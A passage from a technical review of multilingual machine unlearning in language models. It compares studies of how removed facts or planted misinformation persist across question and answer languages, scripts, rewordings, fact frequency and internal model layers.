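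The grids therefore show some signs of reinforcement under preference training, gradient ascent and NPO, but no repeated runs confirm them. None of the four studies repeated the planted-news experiment, so they also do not show how often unlearning makes real misinformation more frequent. A direct test would plant false claims in one language, start from languages in which the model occasionally states them, and repeat the training and unlearning several times.

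## Question language, answer language, script and wording

In most of the pairwise tests, the model answered in the language of the question. A statement such as "the model forgot the claim in Hindi" may therefore describe only one of several ways in which a Hindi speaker could reach it. In the invented bakery example, where the model learned the sawdust story in German, a user could:

- ask in Hindi and get the answer in Hindi
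- ask in Hindi and request the answer in German
- ask in German and request the answer in Hindi
- type the Hindi question in Latin letters
- replace "What did the inspectors find?" with "Tell me what the inspectors found"

Unlearning can block some of these and leave others open, so each needs its own test.

### A benchmark of 174 languages and scripts

Skow and colleagues built the broadest test of this kind, the Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor. It covers 174 language-script combinations, 101 of which they class as low-resource. Its main results use TOFU, with 10% of the invented authors in the forget set.

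The experiment used three small open models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B), each trained on the facts in one of 27 languages at a time, which gave 81 trained models. Each of these then unlearned the facts in its learning language with SimNPO, gradient difference and RMU separately, which gave 243 unlearned models. Another 44 came from versions of Tiny Aya that had learned the facts in three languages, for a total of 287. Each trained model has its own retrained reference, and unlearning stopped at the same level of progress in the unlearning language.

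The 174 options for the question and 174 for the answer give 30,276 possible combinations for each model. Skow and colleagues scored fewer than 900 of them. The scored combinations vary the question language, the answer language or both together, with the learning language or English as the fixed language.

All the main scores are answer likelihoods, which are easy to measure but unreliable for languages a model handles very poorly. For example, Llama scored 25.7% in Igbo on a four-choice reading test, where guessing would give 25%. The likelihood of an Igbo answer is therefore poor evidence of what an Igbo speaker would get from the model.

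### Removal by route

The table shows how much training raised the likelihood of the expected answers on three kinds of route, and what percentage of that access each method then removed. In the last two rows, the question and answer are both in the same language, which is not the learning language.

| Route | Gain from training | Removed by SimNPO | Removed by gradient difference | Removed by RMU |
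|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer in the learning language | 0.82 | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Question in another language, answer in the learning language | 0.47 | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Question and answer in another language | 0.09 | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Share of other languages with at least 90% removed | – | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
| Access left in the worst language | – | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

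The models kept more than half of the gain from training when only the question language changed, but only about a tenth when the answer language changed too. They could often find the fact when asked in another language, but had trouble expressing it in a language they had not learned it in. English was the most effective question language in all three model families.

The stopping rule makes the three methods nearly equal in the first row, so they differ mainly in the other rows. RMU matched the reference almost exactly in the learning language but reached 90% removal in fewer than one in five of the other languages. A developer who tested only the learning language would have had no reason to prefer one method over another.

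Gradient difference has the highest figures, but a removal of 110.5% is an error because it falls below the reference, which the method is meant to match. The cause may be general damage or a learned avoidance of one particular answer. Such avoidance can reveal that someone tried to remove that answer.

Overshooting in some languages also raises the average, which can hide weak removal in others. If removal were 150% in two languages and 31.5% in a third, the average would be 110.5%, even though the third language would keep more than two-thirds of its access. In the actual results for gradient difference, removal was below 90% in nearly 29% of languages, and the language with the least removal kept about a quarter of its access.

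The overshoot may be small in absolute terms. If training had raised the likelihood to 0.09 above the reference, removing 110.5% of that increase would leave it about 0.01 below the reference. Scores on the same routes for facts that the models were meant to keep would show whether the overshoot reflects damage.

The percentages can also be misleading, because a route that keeps a smaller share of its access can still have more left if it started with more. SimNPO left 9.0% of the access when only the question language changed and 18.2% when both languages changed, but changing only the question language had given much more access before unlearning. Multiplying the percentages by the gains gives about 0.042 of likelihood left when only the question language changed and 0.016 when both changed. For RMU, the figures are 0.042 and 0.033. These are rough estimates, because the table measures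 gains against the original model instead of the reference. They suggest that a Hindi speaker looking for the sawdust story would be more likely to get it by requesting the answer in German.

There is also no short list of languages that a developer could check. For each of 70 unlearned models per method, Skow and colleagues identified the language with the most access left, excluding languages in which training had added little. With RMU, it was Russian in 27 models and English in 10. With SimNPO, no language had the most access left in more than five models, and the most frequent were Kannada, Kamba (a Bantu language of Kenya) and North Levantine Arabic. Every model unlearned with SimNPO or RMU had at least one language above the reference. With gradient difference, 12 of the 70 models had none, and 9 of those 12 were Llama models.

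Languages that gained the most access during training also tended to lose the most during unlearning. When only the question language changed, the rank correlation between gain and loss was 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model and method. A larger loss does not mean that unlearning was more complete, since a fall from 0.9 to 0.3 leaves more behind than a fall from 0.2 to 0. Skow and colleagues also point out that gain and loss are both calculated from the score after training, which by itself makes them rise and fall together.

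### The same question in two scripts

Skow and colleagues tested script separately by writing Hindi questions in either Devanagari, the usual script, or Latin letters. The expected answers stayed in Devanagari. One example question was which genre Kalkidan Abera, an invented author, mainly writes in. The table shows the likelihood of the expected answer before and after unlearning with romanised questions.

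| Script of the question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Latin letters | 0.538 | below 0.001 |
| Devanagari | 0.984 | 0.955 |

The model had to produce the same answer in both rows. Unlearning made that answer very unlikely after one spelling of the question but hardly changed its probability after the other, so unlearning had not removed the fact. Skow and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress particular forms of a question rather than its meaning.

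The remaining fall is a little larger than it looks, because the score is an average per token. For a 20-token answer, the probability of the whole sentence would have dropped from 72% to 40%, though the fact would still be easy to obtain.

A larger test, covering 318 facts, two model families and two unlearning methods, confirms that the script matters. Models unlearned the facts in one script and were tested in both, and the test was repeated with the scripts swapped. The loss on the expected answer rose more when the test question was in the script of the forget set than when it was in the other script. The difference was 6.05 with SimNPO and 8.26 with RMU, with narrow confidence intervals far from zero.

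These averages do not show how much access remained in the other script. If the loss rose by 6 in the matching script and not at all in the other, the difference would be 6 and the model could still produce the misinformation in the other script as easily as before. If the loss rose by 9 and 3, the difference would also be 6, but a rise of 3 per token cuts each token's probability to about 5% of its former value. Unlearning could have gone further than necessary in this way because every run had 100 updates, regardless of how much it had already removed. Only the single example shows the other script almost unaffected.

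The romanised example also uses a formal transliteration with accent marks, as in "Mujhē batāiē" for "tell me". People who type Hindi in Latin letters usually omit the marks and spell less consistently. Their questions are in effect a third form, which neither forget set contained.

This result seems to conflict with Lizzo and Heck's finding that the remaining gap was almost the same in romanised and native-script Hindi. But they had unlearned the facts in English, so neither Hindi script matched the forget set. The two results would be consistent if script matters mainly when the forget set is in the same language as the question and uses only one of that language's scripts. This is an inference, since no experiment has compared the two situations in one model.

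### Rewording the question

To vary the wording, Skow and colleagues used a scheme of 25 paraphrase types, including a control that leaves the question unchanged. GPT-5.4 wrote 52,916 rewordings of TOFU's 4,000 questions. Each question got only about 13 on average because not every type suits every question.

They then compared types in pairs on the same English questions, and the type that made the expected answer more likely won. Of the nine types they ranked, the table shows the three with the highest win rates after unlearning with SimNPO and the one with the lowest. The examples apply the types to the bakery story.

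| Type | Example | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | Can you say what the inspectors found? | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Subordination | What did the inspectors who visited Holt find? | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Sentence form | Tell me what the inspectors found. | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Word order | At Holt, what did the inspectors find? | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Rewordings involving modal verbs left the answer most accessible in all three model families, though only 28 questions had one. Their lead was even larger before unlearning, so SimNPO reduced it rather than creating it. The rates for rewordings involving subordination and sentence form rose by about 4 points, which is weak evidence that unlearning generalised less well to them.

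A win rate also doesn't show how large the differences are. A likelihood of 0.021 against 0.020 counts as a win, just as 0.8 against 0.2 does. Skow and colleagues give one example with a large difference, in which the model had to name an author given the author's place and date of birth. After unlearning, the expected answer had a likelihood of 0.827 when the question began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when it began with "What is" and gave the date before the place.

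Even this difference may have little to do with the name. TOFU answers often repeat details from the question, and those words are easier to predict if the question gives them in the same order as the answer. Measuring the likelihood of the name alone would show whether the name contributes to the difference.

### Requesting a different answer language

Two other studies tested what happens when the user specifies the answer language, and they got opposite results. Before any unlearning, Xiang and colleagues asked their Qwen2.5 models, each of which had learned the facts in one language, questions in the other four. They then repeated the questions with an added sentence that required an answer in the learning language. The table shows how many points the scores rose, on a scale from 0 to 100.

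| Learning language | English questions | Chinese questions | German questions | Russian questions | Turkish questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 29 | 61 | 30 | 27 |
| Chinese | 11 | – | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| German | 33 | 22 | – | 5 | 18 |
| Russian | 20 | 8 | 15 | – | 7 |
| Turkish | 33 | 11 | 22 | 17 | – |

Every score rose, by 20 points on average. The model that learned in English scored 11 on German questions by default and would reach about 72 with English answers. The question language still mattered, because the model that learned in Chinese gained only 10 to 12 points and stayed far below its score of 82 on Chinese questions.

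Xiang and colleagues infer that the models could retrieve the facts from foreign questions but could not state them in the question language. They also found that language pairs with larger gains tended to show stronger transfer of unlearning. The correlation was 0.50, which accounts for a quarter of the variation. However, they wrote the added sentence in the answer language, so a German question ended with a sentence in English. That sentence's language may itself have helped the model recall facts it had learned in English.

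Shao and colleagues found the reverse in CLLPU. When they told unlearned Llama 3.1 models to answer in a different language from the question's, the average word-overlap score for the removed facts fell from 0.066 to 0.024. In their second setting, where models had to forget facts in only one language, the score fell from 0.042 to 0.020. A few combinations, such as Arabic questions with Thai answers, scored higher than the rest. Shao and colleagues conclude that asking and answering in the same language is the stricter test of unlearning.

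Switching the answer language did not help in CLLPU, probably because the models had learned every fact in ten languages, always with question and answer in the same one. A model that has learned a fact only in English can state it well only in English, and the added sentence directs it to answer in English. The CLLPU models already answered by default in a language in which they had learned the fact, and switching forced them into a combination of question and answer languages they had never seen.

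Two other results support this explanation. In the Tensor, models that had learned in one language also had much better access when the answer was in that language, with a gain of 0.47 compared with 0.09. That result used likelihoods, so the benefit that Xiang and colleagues found is unlikely to come from their entailment scores. When Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 on the facts in all five languages, it scored between 92 and 100 in each, so it could gain at most 8 points. The explanation is still an inference, because nobody has run the switching test on models that differ only in how many languages they learned from.

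It also does not explain why the scores in CLLPU fell instead of staying level. Scores for the facts the model was meant to keep fell as well, and Shao and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the difficulty of answering in a prescribed language. Scoring by word overlap probably adds to the drop, because correct answers in unfamiliar wording get lower scores. When Xiang and colleagues compared scoring methods with human judgements in English, Chinese and German, word overlap matched the human judgements in 62% to 68% of cases and the entailment model in 87% to 93%.

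The CLLPU models had almost nothing left to recover, because their starting score of 0.066 was already well below the 0.21 of the reference model that had never seen the facts. A further fall cannot show whether switching would expose a claim that had partly survived. For a rumour that a model learned in one language, the Tensor is the better guide, and it suggests testers should also request answers in that language.

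### Why rewording mattered in only one benchmark

Shao and colleagues also compared the three rewordings of each CLLPU question with the original. For the removed facts, average scores on the rewordings ranged from 3.7 points below to 1.6 points above those on the original wording. Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting generalises well to new wording, whereas Skow and colleagues conclude that wording affects how accessible the removed facts remain.

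The number of learning languages is a poor explanation here. The same CLLPU models were sensitive to wording on the facts they were meant to keep, where the rewordings lowered scores by up to 20.7 points. Learning in ten languages had therefore not made them indifferent to how a question was phrased. (Unlearning may have increased this sensitivity, because it rehearsed those facts only in their original wording.)

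The choice of measure is a more likely reason. Suppose a rewording raises the probability of the expected answer, "sawdust", from 0.01 to 0.05. The rewording scores higher in the Tensor's comparison, but the model will still write something else 95% of the time, so a word-overlap score on written answers would usually not change. A difference was also harder to detect in CLLPU because strong unlearning had suppressed the removed facts in every wording, so the starting scores were low.

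Both findings can therefore be correct. Wording changes the probability of a removed answer, but after strong unlearning the change is seldom large enough to make the model give that answer again. This too is an inference, and testing it would require both kinds of score on the same models, with a retrained reference for each wording.

Small average changes can also hide a few complete recoveries. If a rewording brought back 2% of the facts, raising each one's score from 0.1 to 0.9, and left the rest unchanged, the average would rise by only 1.6 points. Across the 500 removed facts in CLLPU's main test, that would be ten facts a user could recover by rephrasing the question.

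## Which kinds of fact persist or return

If the facts that a user can recover by rephrasing a question have something in common, a developer who tried to remove them could predict which claims need the most testing. This is difficult because a "type" of fact combines several properties. For example, the claim that inspectors found sawdust in Holt's bread is false, and it may have appeared in the training text ten times or ten thousand times. It links a company to a contaminant, so a user can ask about either one. It may also stand alone, or follow from other claims that the model has learned, such as a report that Holt recalled its bread because of wood fibres. Most experiments on these properties use true or invented facts in English and measure what remains straight after unlearning, not what returns later.

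### How often the model read the fact

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they could control how often each fact appeared. They invented 10,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. A high-count group, about a sixth of the people, had ten times as many biographies as the others. A low-count group of the same size had no extra copies. The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, to learn how to answer questions. None of these questions were about people in the high-count or low-count groups, so the models could answer questions about those people only from the biographies.

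The four models had 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters. By the end of training, they scored about 80% on questions about either group. They reached that level sooner on the high-count facts, but one could not tell from the final scores that one group would be harder to unlearn.

Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute at a time, such as the employer, using only question-answer pairs. They tested the models with both questions and unfinished biographies that stopped just before the attribute. In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on employers pushed the question score below 20% in both groups. But when the model completed biographies, it scored about 20 points higher on the high-count group than on the other. Testing with questions alone would have missed this effect of frequency. Other attributes, the larger models and SimNPO gave similar results.

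The problem was worse in larger models, where gradient ascent suppressed answers to questions but left more of the ability to complete the biographies.

Training the models to answer "I don't know" was the exception. They learned the refusal, but their biography scores never fell below 98% in either group, so too little was removed to show a frequency effect. Preference training may remove more because it also lowers the probability of the learned answer.

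The experiment does not separate the effect of repetition from that of varied wording, because each extra copy of a high-count biography was worded differently. Repeating one wording ten times would test repetition alone. The distinction may matter little for real rumours, because popular ones usually circulate in many versions. The low-count facts were also far from rare, since training ran through the whole dataset 100 times and each biography appeared at least once per pass.

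To test unlearning on real facts, Krishnan and colleagues used OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that text. They then had the model unlearn either 100 rare facts or 100 common ones, with facts of medium frequency as the retain set.

| Facts | Rare example | Common example | Median count, rare | Median count, common |
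|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Kiribati, Tarawa | France, Paris | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | *The Ruby in the Smoke*, Philip Pullman | *Twilight*, Stephenie Meyer | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed Wikipedia facts | *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*, Namco | Canada, North America | 226 | 185,913 |

For the same loss of general usefulness, unlearning weakened rare facts more than common ones in all three datasets. Some common facts still appeared in answers to reworded questions. Others disappeared from the answers, but the model still scored 99% or more when the researchers showed it the question with its correct answer and asked "true or false?" If misinformation behaves the same way, a model might stop stating a false claim but still confirm it when a user asks whether it is true.

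The 99% figure is less reliable than the difference between rare and common facts. All the tested facts were correct, so a model that tended to answer "true" would score well whatever it had forgotten. The prompt also began with ten worked examples, one of which wrongly marks the statement that sharks are not mammals as false. Neither flaw explains why rare facts scored lower than common ones on the same test.

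Frequency may still not be the only cause. A model can often infer a common fact from other knowledge. It could infer that Canada is in North America from its neighbours, and it could use related knowledge to answer another common question, what brewing produces. It has no similar way to infer the publisher of *Pac-Man Pinball Advance*. The counts also include any passage that mentions both halves of the fact, even if it doesn't connect them. For a rumour, a count like this would include articles that debunk it.

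Unlearning could work better in the language a fact was learned in partly because the fact appears more often in that language. In Xiang and colleagues' single-language models, every copy of a fact was in one language, so the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of repetition. A rumour with 10,000 copies in German and 50 in English might survive an English forget set mainly because most of the copies are in German. Krishnan and colleagues' English experiments make this explanation plausible but don't test it.

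### Names, parents and genres

The relation that a fact states has a much less consistent effect. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, studied models that can also use a memory and a search tool, but they first tested the models alone. Their forget set had 200 TOFU questions about ten authors, which they sorted by topic using keywords. They scored answers by the words shared with the expected answer. If $T_p$ and $T_r$ are the words of the two texts, counted with repeats, the score is:

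$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|T_p \cap T_r|}{|T_p| + |T_r|}$$

The table gives the scores before and after unlearning with NPO, in per cent.

| Question about | Number of questions | Qwen3 8B before | Qwen3 8B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | 10 | 51.0 | 1.7 | 59.1 | 37.3 |
| Genre | 11 | 52.6 | 3.8 | 62.7 | 31.5 |
| Parents | 20 | 46.1 | 31.0 | 50.8 | 18.8 |
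| Birthplace and origin | 19 | 42.0 | 28.5 | 48.8 | 24.7 |
| Awards | 21 | 45.2 | 20.5 | 57.0 | 23.7 |
| Books | 46 | 43.2 | 23.9 | 47.7 | 30.1 |

Qwen3 seems to have lost the names and genres and kept the parents and birthplaces. In Llama the order is nearly reversed, with names scoring highest and parents lowest. The order also depends on the unlearning method. When Lin and colleagues replaced NPO with gradient ascent plus a penalty on changed predictions for the retain set, Qwen3 scored 23.9% on names and only 10.6% on birthplaces.

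The score of 1.7% for names is also too low to indicate clean forgetting. A model that had lost only the name could still score well by using the usual sentence. If the expected answer is "The author's full name is Raven Marais" and the model answers "The author's full name is John Smith", the two share six of eight words (the scorer splits "author's" in two), which gives 75%. Qwen3 had probably stopped answering these questions in the expected form. NPO also lowered Qwen3's average score on the authors it was meant to remember from 43.4% to 24.7%, nearly as large a fall as on the authors it was meant to forget.

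The 31.0% for parents has the opposite weakness, because an answer can score points without containing the fact. In one example from the same model, the expected answer mentioned an author's lawyer father and zoologist mother. The model described an upbringing between city and countryside and mentioned neither profession, but still scored 22.5%. The study has no retrained reference for these question types, so there is no way to tell how much of the 31.0% is knowledge about parents.

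Averaged over both models and three unlearning methods, answers about books kept the largest share of their original score (66%) and answers about genre the smallest (54%). Most of that gap comes from NPO on Qwen3, without which the shares are 68% and 63%. Lin and colleagues do not claim that the breakdown is statistically significant, and developers cannot rely on it to decide which relations to watch.

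### Asking for the company or for the contaminant

A user can ask about the bakery rumour in two directions, starting from the bakery (what did inspectors find at Holt?) or from the claim (which bakery chain had sawdust in its bread?). Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, tested both directions. They treat knowledge as a network of entities linked by facts, such as "studied at" linking Harry Potter to Hogwarts. They aimed to remove everything a model knew about a person, and tested this for 30 real people with two fill-in-the-blank tasks. One hid the person's name in a Wikipedia article, and the other hid an attribute in a sentence that named the person.

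The test included only facts that the model had answered correctly before unlearning, so every score started at 100%. The next table shows the percentage that the model still answered correctly after unlearning.

| Treatment | Mistral 7B, name | Mistral 7B, attribute | Llama 3.1 8B, name | Llama 3.1 8B, attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 22.6% | 80.4% | 33.5% | 86.1% |
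| NPO on Wikipedia articles | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| Gradient ascent on the model's own descriptions of the person | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Gradient ascent on attributes only | 80.1% | 23.9% | 55.3% | 37.6% |

In the first three rows, the attributes were at least as hard to remove as the names. Yamashita and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that attributes are spread over many relations, such as occupation, birthplace and citizenship, while a name is a single target. The second is that names are proper nouns, which may be easier to remove than common nouns, and attributes are more often common nouns. To test the second explanation, they applied one step of gradient ascent and measured how much the loss rose on individual attribute words. In Mistral it rose by 0.037 for proper nouns and 0.016 for common nouns, and in Llama by 0.0093 and 0.0040. Both differences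 were statistically significant, but a single step doesn't show what the result of full unlearning would be.

In Lin and colleagues' results for Qwen3, birthplaces disappeared before genres with one method, but genres disappeared first with NPO. Birthplaces are proper nouns, so these results don't support the idea that proper nouns are easier to remove in general. Any effect of word type is small enough for the choice of method to outweigh it.

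The last row of the table suggests a simpler explanation. In that row, the objective lowered the probability of the attribute given the name, but not that of the name given the attribute. The names, which the training had not targeted, persisted, reversing the usual order. A forget set of question-answer pairs has the same limitation if the loss covers only the answers. If every question is about what inspectors found at Holt, training lowers the probability of "sawdust" but does not directly affect "Holt" as an answer to the reverse question. Developers should therefore write and test questions in both directions.

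Yamashita and colleagues checked whether the models kept facts about other people, but not whether unlearning could remove one fact about a person and leave the rest, which is what removing a rumour usually requires.

### Predicting difficulty from inside the model

Some facts may resist because of how a particular model produces them, which neither their frequency nor their topic would reveal. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict this from the model's circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that contribute most to a particular answer. Their procedure on TOFU, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, was:

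1. Search for the examples that unlearning removes most easily and those that survive it, repeat this with five random seeds, and keep the examples that come up every time.
2. Extract a typical circuit for the easy examples and one for the hard examples from the original model.
3. Extract the circuit of any other example and measure its similarity to both.

Write $s_E$ for the similarity to the easy circuit and $s_H$ for the similarity to the hard one. The difficulty score is:

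$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

The score runs from 0 for an example with the easy circuit to 1 for one with the hard circuit. An example with similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 would score 0.4/0.6, or 0.67.

Cheng and colleagues then used the score to choose new forget sets and unlearned each with the same settings. The table shows how far the answers differed from the expected text, measured as 100 minus the ROUGE score. This difference was 22.0 before unlearning. UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions after lowering the probability of the unwanted words.

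| Method | Usual forget set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

The hard sets lowered the average by 14.1 points, while the easy sets raised it by only 3.3. With the hard sets, the models also retained slightly less of what they were meant to keep. Circuits for easy examples relied more on connections in the early and middle layers, while circuits for hard examples relied more on later layers and direct connections to the output. For example, one connection from a late layer to the output appeared in 36% of the hard circuits and 20% of the easy ones.

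The score was almost uncorrelated with text length (−0.02), and Cheng and colleagues found no common topic among the most frequent words in each group. Their word lists suggest that some invented authors were harder to forget than others. The name Kalkidan Abera appears 20 times in the hard group and is not among the ten most common word pairs in the easy one. "Genre" appears 45 times in the hard group and 28 times in the easy one, although genre lost the most of any topic in Lin and colleagues' averages. A breakdown by relation could settle whether facts about genre are harder to forget, but the study does not give one.

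Another measure of difficulty counts a fact as hard to remove if small random changes to the parameters barely affect its probability. Its correlation with Cheng and colleagues' score was −0.27, so facts that ranked as hard on one measure tended slightly to rank as easy on the other. Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign that their score captures something new. It also means that whether a fact counts as hard to unlearn still depends on the measure, even within one model. Their score remains useful for finding test cases, since preparing the two reference circuits for a 400-question forget set took only about an hour. However, those circuits come from examples that had already resisted or yielded to unlearning in TOFU, and a developer trying to remove a real rumour would first have to find similar examples.

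### True and false claims

Almost all of this evidence concerns facts that are true or that contradict nothing the model knows. When a false claim has a true rival, the rival could affect how completely unlearning works. Suppose a model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $q$. If unlearning reduces the false answer to zero and the others grow in proportion, the new probability of the true answer is:

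$$q' = \frac{q}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$, the true answer rises to 67%. If the true answer was unlikely to begin with, at $q = 0.01$, it rises to only 3%, and the rest goes to other replies. By this reasoning, Paris should replace a false capital of France, but the planted museum story has no true counterpart. Real unlearning need not raise the other answers in proportion, because it can make the true answer less likely along with the false one.

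In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) give a small demonstration of how such damage spreads. They calculated the parameter change that would make a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" and compared it with the changes that would unlearn other sentences. A similarity of 100% means that the two changes point in the same direction.

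| Sentence | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The capital of Spain is Madrid | 84% |
| The Paris sentence in German | 54% |
| The Paris sentence in Spanish | 48% |
| The Paris sentence in Russian | 16% |
| The Paris sentence in Portuguese | 4% |
| Four facts about chemistry, in English | 7–10% |

Unlearning the true capital hardly affected false statements. This is weak evidence about misinformation, because the model had not learned those statements and already assigned them a low probability, so unlearning had little to disrupt. A rumour repeated in hundreds of training articles may be stored in the model's parameters in the same way as a true fact. The demonstration also tests how unlearning a true fact affects false ones, while a developer removing misinformation needs to know how unlearning a false claim affects true ones.

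A fair comparison would teach a model pairs of claims matched in wording, relation and frequency, with one claim in each pair contradicting something the model had already learned. If unlearning removed the contradictory claims faster, existing benchmarks would underestimate how well it works on that kind of misinformation. If it removed both kinds at the same rate, results on facts about invented authors would be a better guide to misinformation than they now seem.

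### Claims that follow from other claims

A model that can no longer recall a claim may still be able to work it out. Let $d$ be the probability that it recalls the claim directly and $i$ the probability that it infers it from something else. If the two are independent, the probability that it produces the claim is:

$$1 - (1-d)(1-i)$$

If unlearning cuts $d$ from 80% to 5% and $i$ stays at 30%, the claim still appears about 34% of the time, even though the developer has largely suppressed the original wording. In the bakery case, the false report of a recall over wood fibres could supply the missing step.

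Some of Tian and Rizoiu's bushfire models behaved in a related way, dropping the inflated number but not the arrests. The invented biographies could have provided a cleaner test because they give both a person's employer and the employer's city. A model that had unlearned the employer might have inferred Microsoft from Redmond. But Krishnan and colleagues left the city out of their unlearning experiments because the models had learned it poorly, and they did not look for such inferences.

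Naming more of the related facts in the forget set may help. Yamashita and colleagues' full method combined the model's own descriptions of a person with a list of facts that the model generated. The first list covered 38% of the tested facts in Mistral and 43% in Llama. When they prompted for each relation separately, coverage rose to almost 90%. Both lists removed all the tested facts, but the longer one did less damage to facts about other people. Accuracy on those facts was 89% instead of 84% in Mistral, and 86% instead of 70% in Llama. For a rumour, the equivalent would be a forget set that names the supporting falsehoods as well as the main claim. Nobody in these studies tested whether that stops a model from inferring the claim.

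### Fact type and language together

The work on fact types uses English, and the multilingual benchmarks mainly report averages over many facts. Sondej and Yang's comparison comes closest to combining the two, but it starts from one sentence. They found that unlearning the French capital in English overlapped more with a different fact in English (84%) than with the same fact in German (54%). In that sense, the change was more specific to English sentences about capitals than to France.

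The Portuguese result also complicates the idea that shared spelling helps removal carry over. Portuguese spells "Paris" as English does, but the similarity was only 4%, compared with 16% for Russian, which uses another alphabet. Sondej and Yang suggest that small connecting words matter, since German "ist" and Spanish "es" resemble "is" more than Portuguese "é" does, but with one sentence per language this is only a guess.

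There are still good reasons to expect fact type and language to interact. The company name "Holt" is the same in English and German, while the contaminant "sawdust" becomes "Sägemehl". An English forget set could therefore weaken German answers that name the company more than those that name the contaminant. The contrast between stereotypes and invented authors in Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues' results also suggests an interaction.

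An experiment to test this could plant claims that vary in four ways: how often they appear (10, 100 or 1,000 times), which relation they state (a name, a place or an occupation), whether they contradict something the model knows, and whether other planted claims support them. That makes 36 kinds of claim. With 20 of each, the experiment would need 720 claims to unlearn for each learning language, plus a matching set to keep. The researchers would unlearn the claims once in English and once in the learning language. They would then ask in every language for the object given the subject and for the subject given the object, and compare the answers with those of a reference model retrained without the claims.

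The study would need this many claims. If about half of them survived, the survival rate for any one kind would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Comparing two frequencies within a language would pool 240 claims at each frequency, reducing the margin to about 9 points. The estimated difference in the effect of frequency between two languages would have a margin of about 13 points. These margins cover only the choice of claims, so the study would also need repeated training runs.

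Another set of claims would show whether repetitions in different languages add up. Some claims would appear 1,000 times in German, some 1,000 times in English, and some 500 times in each. If only the total mattered, all three groups would be equally hard to remove with a forget set in both languages. If the model stored a claim separately for each language, the mixed group would be easier to remove, because each of its claims would have appeared only half as often in either language.

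## What remains inside the model after unlearning

A model might store a claim once, in a form shared across languages, or separately for each language. Tests of its written answers can't easily distinguish these two cases, and they also can't show whether the model still contains a claim that no longer appears in its answers. Some researchers have therefore compared a model's activations before and after unlearning, or edited its weights directly.

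### Three stages of processing

A language model passes each question through a stack of layers, usually about 30 in models of this size. According to a widely held account, a multilingual model does this in three stages. The first layers process the question in its original language, the middle layers use a representation of meaning that is largely the same for every language, and the last layers turn the result into words in the language of the answer.

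*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) found evidence for this in Llama 2. The researchers gave the model non-English prompts with only one correct next word, and decoded the activations after each layer as if it were the last. In the middle layers, the decoded word already had the right meaning, but its English form was the more probable one. The form in the prompt's language became more probable only in the last layers.

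Decoding shows what an observer can read from a model's activations, which may differ from what the model uses. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) tested what the model uses by moving activations between prompts. The researchers averaged the activations for one word over several languages and inserted the average into a prompt about a different word. The model then produced the first word in the language that prompt required. It did this better with the average than with activations from a single language. If each language had used its own representation, averaging should have blurred the meaning. The improvement also appeared in models from Mistral, Alibaba and Cohere.

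The stages begin and end at different depths in different models. In a 24-layer model that *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) examined, candidate translations in different languages separated only in the last eight layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) traced which internal features contributed to the answers of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and found the same three stages.

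Most of these experiments used single words, whereas a rumour claims a relation between two things. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) used factual questions and found that the middle-to-upper layers of Llama 2 decoded mainly into English, even when the questions were in Chinese. In BLOOM, another open multilingual model, these layers decoded into a mixture of English, French, Spanish and German. Researchers still disagree about whether the shared stage is neutral between languages or essentially English.

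*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) favours the second view, but also cites a study of three other models that divides factual recall into two steps. The model first looks up what it associates with a subject, then picks out the answer, and the study found that only the second step depended on the language. In the bakery example, all languages would share the step from "Holt" to its associations, but not the step from there to "sawdust" or "Sägemehl".

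### What each site of unlearning predicts

Write $\mathrm{In}_q$ for the stage that reads question language $q$, $\mathrm{Mid}$ for the shared stage and $\mathrm{Out}_a$ for the stage that writes answer language $a$. The answer to a question $x$ is then:

$$y = \mathrm{Out}_a\big(\mathrm{Mid}(\mathrm{In}_q(x))\big)$$

Every route passes through $\mathrm{Mid}$, but only some pass through the English versions of the other two stages. With five languages and an English forget set, the predictions are:

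| Stage that unlearning changes | Where the claim should disappear | Routes blocked, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading English | English questions, any answer language | 5 |
| Shared meaning | Everywhere | 25 |
| Writing English | Any question language, English answers | 5 |

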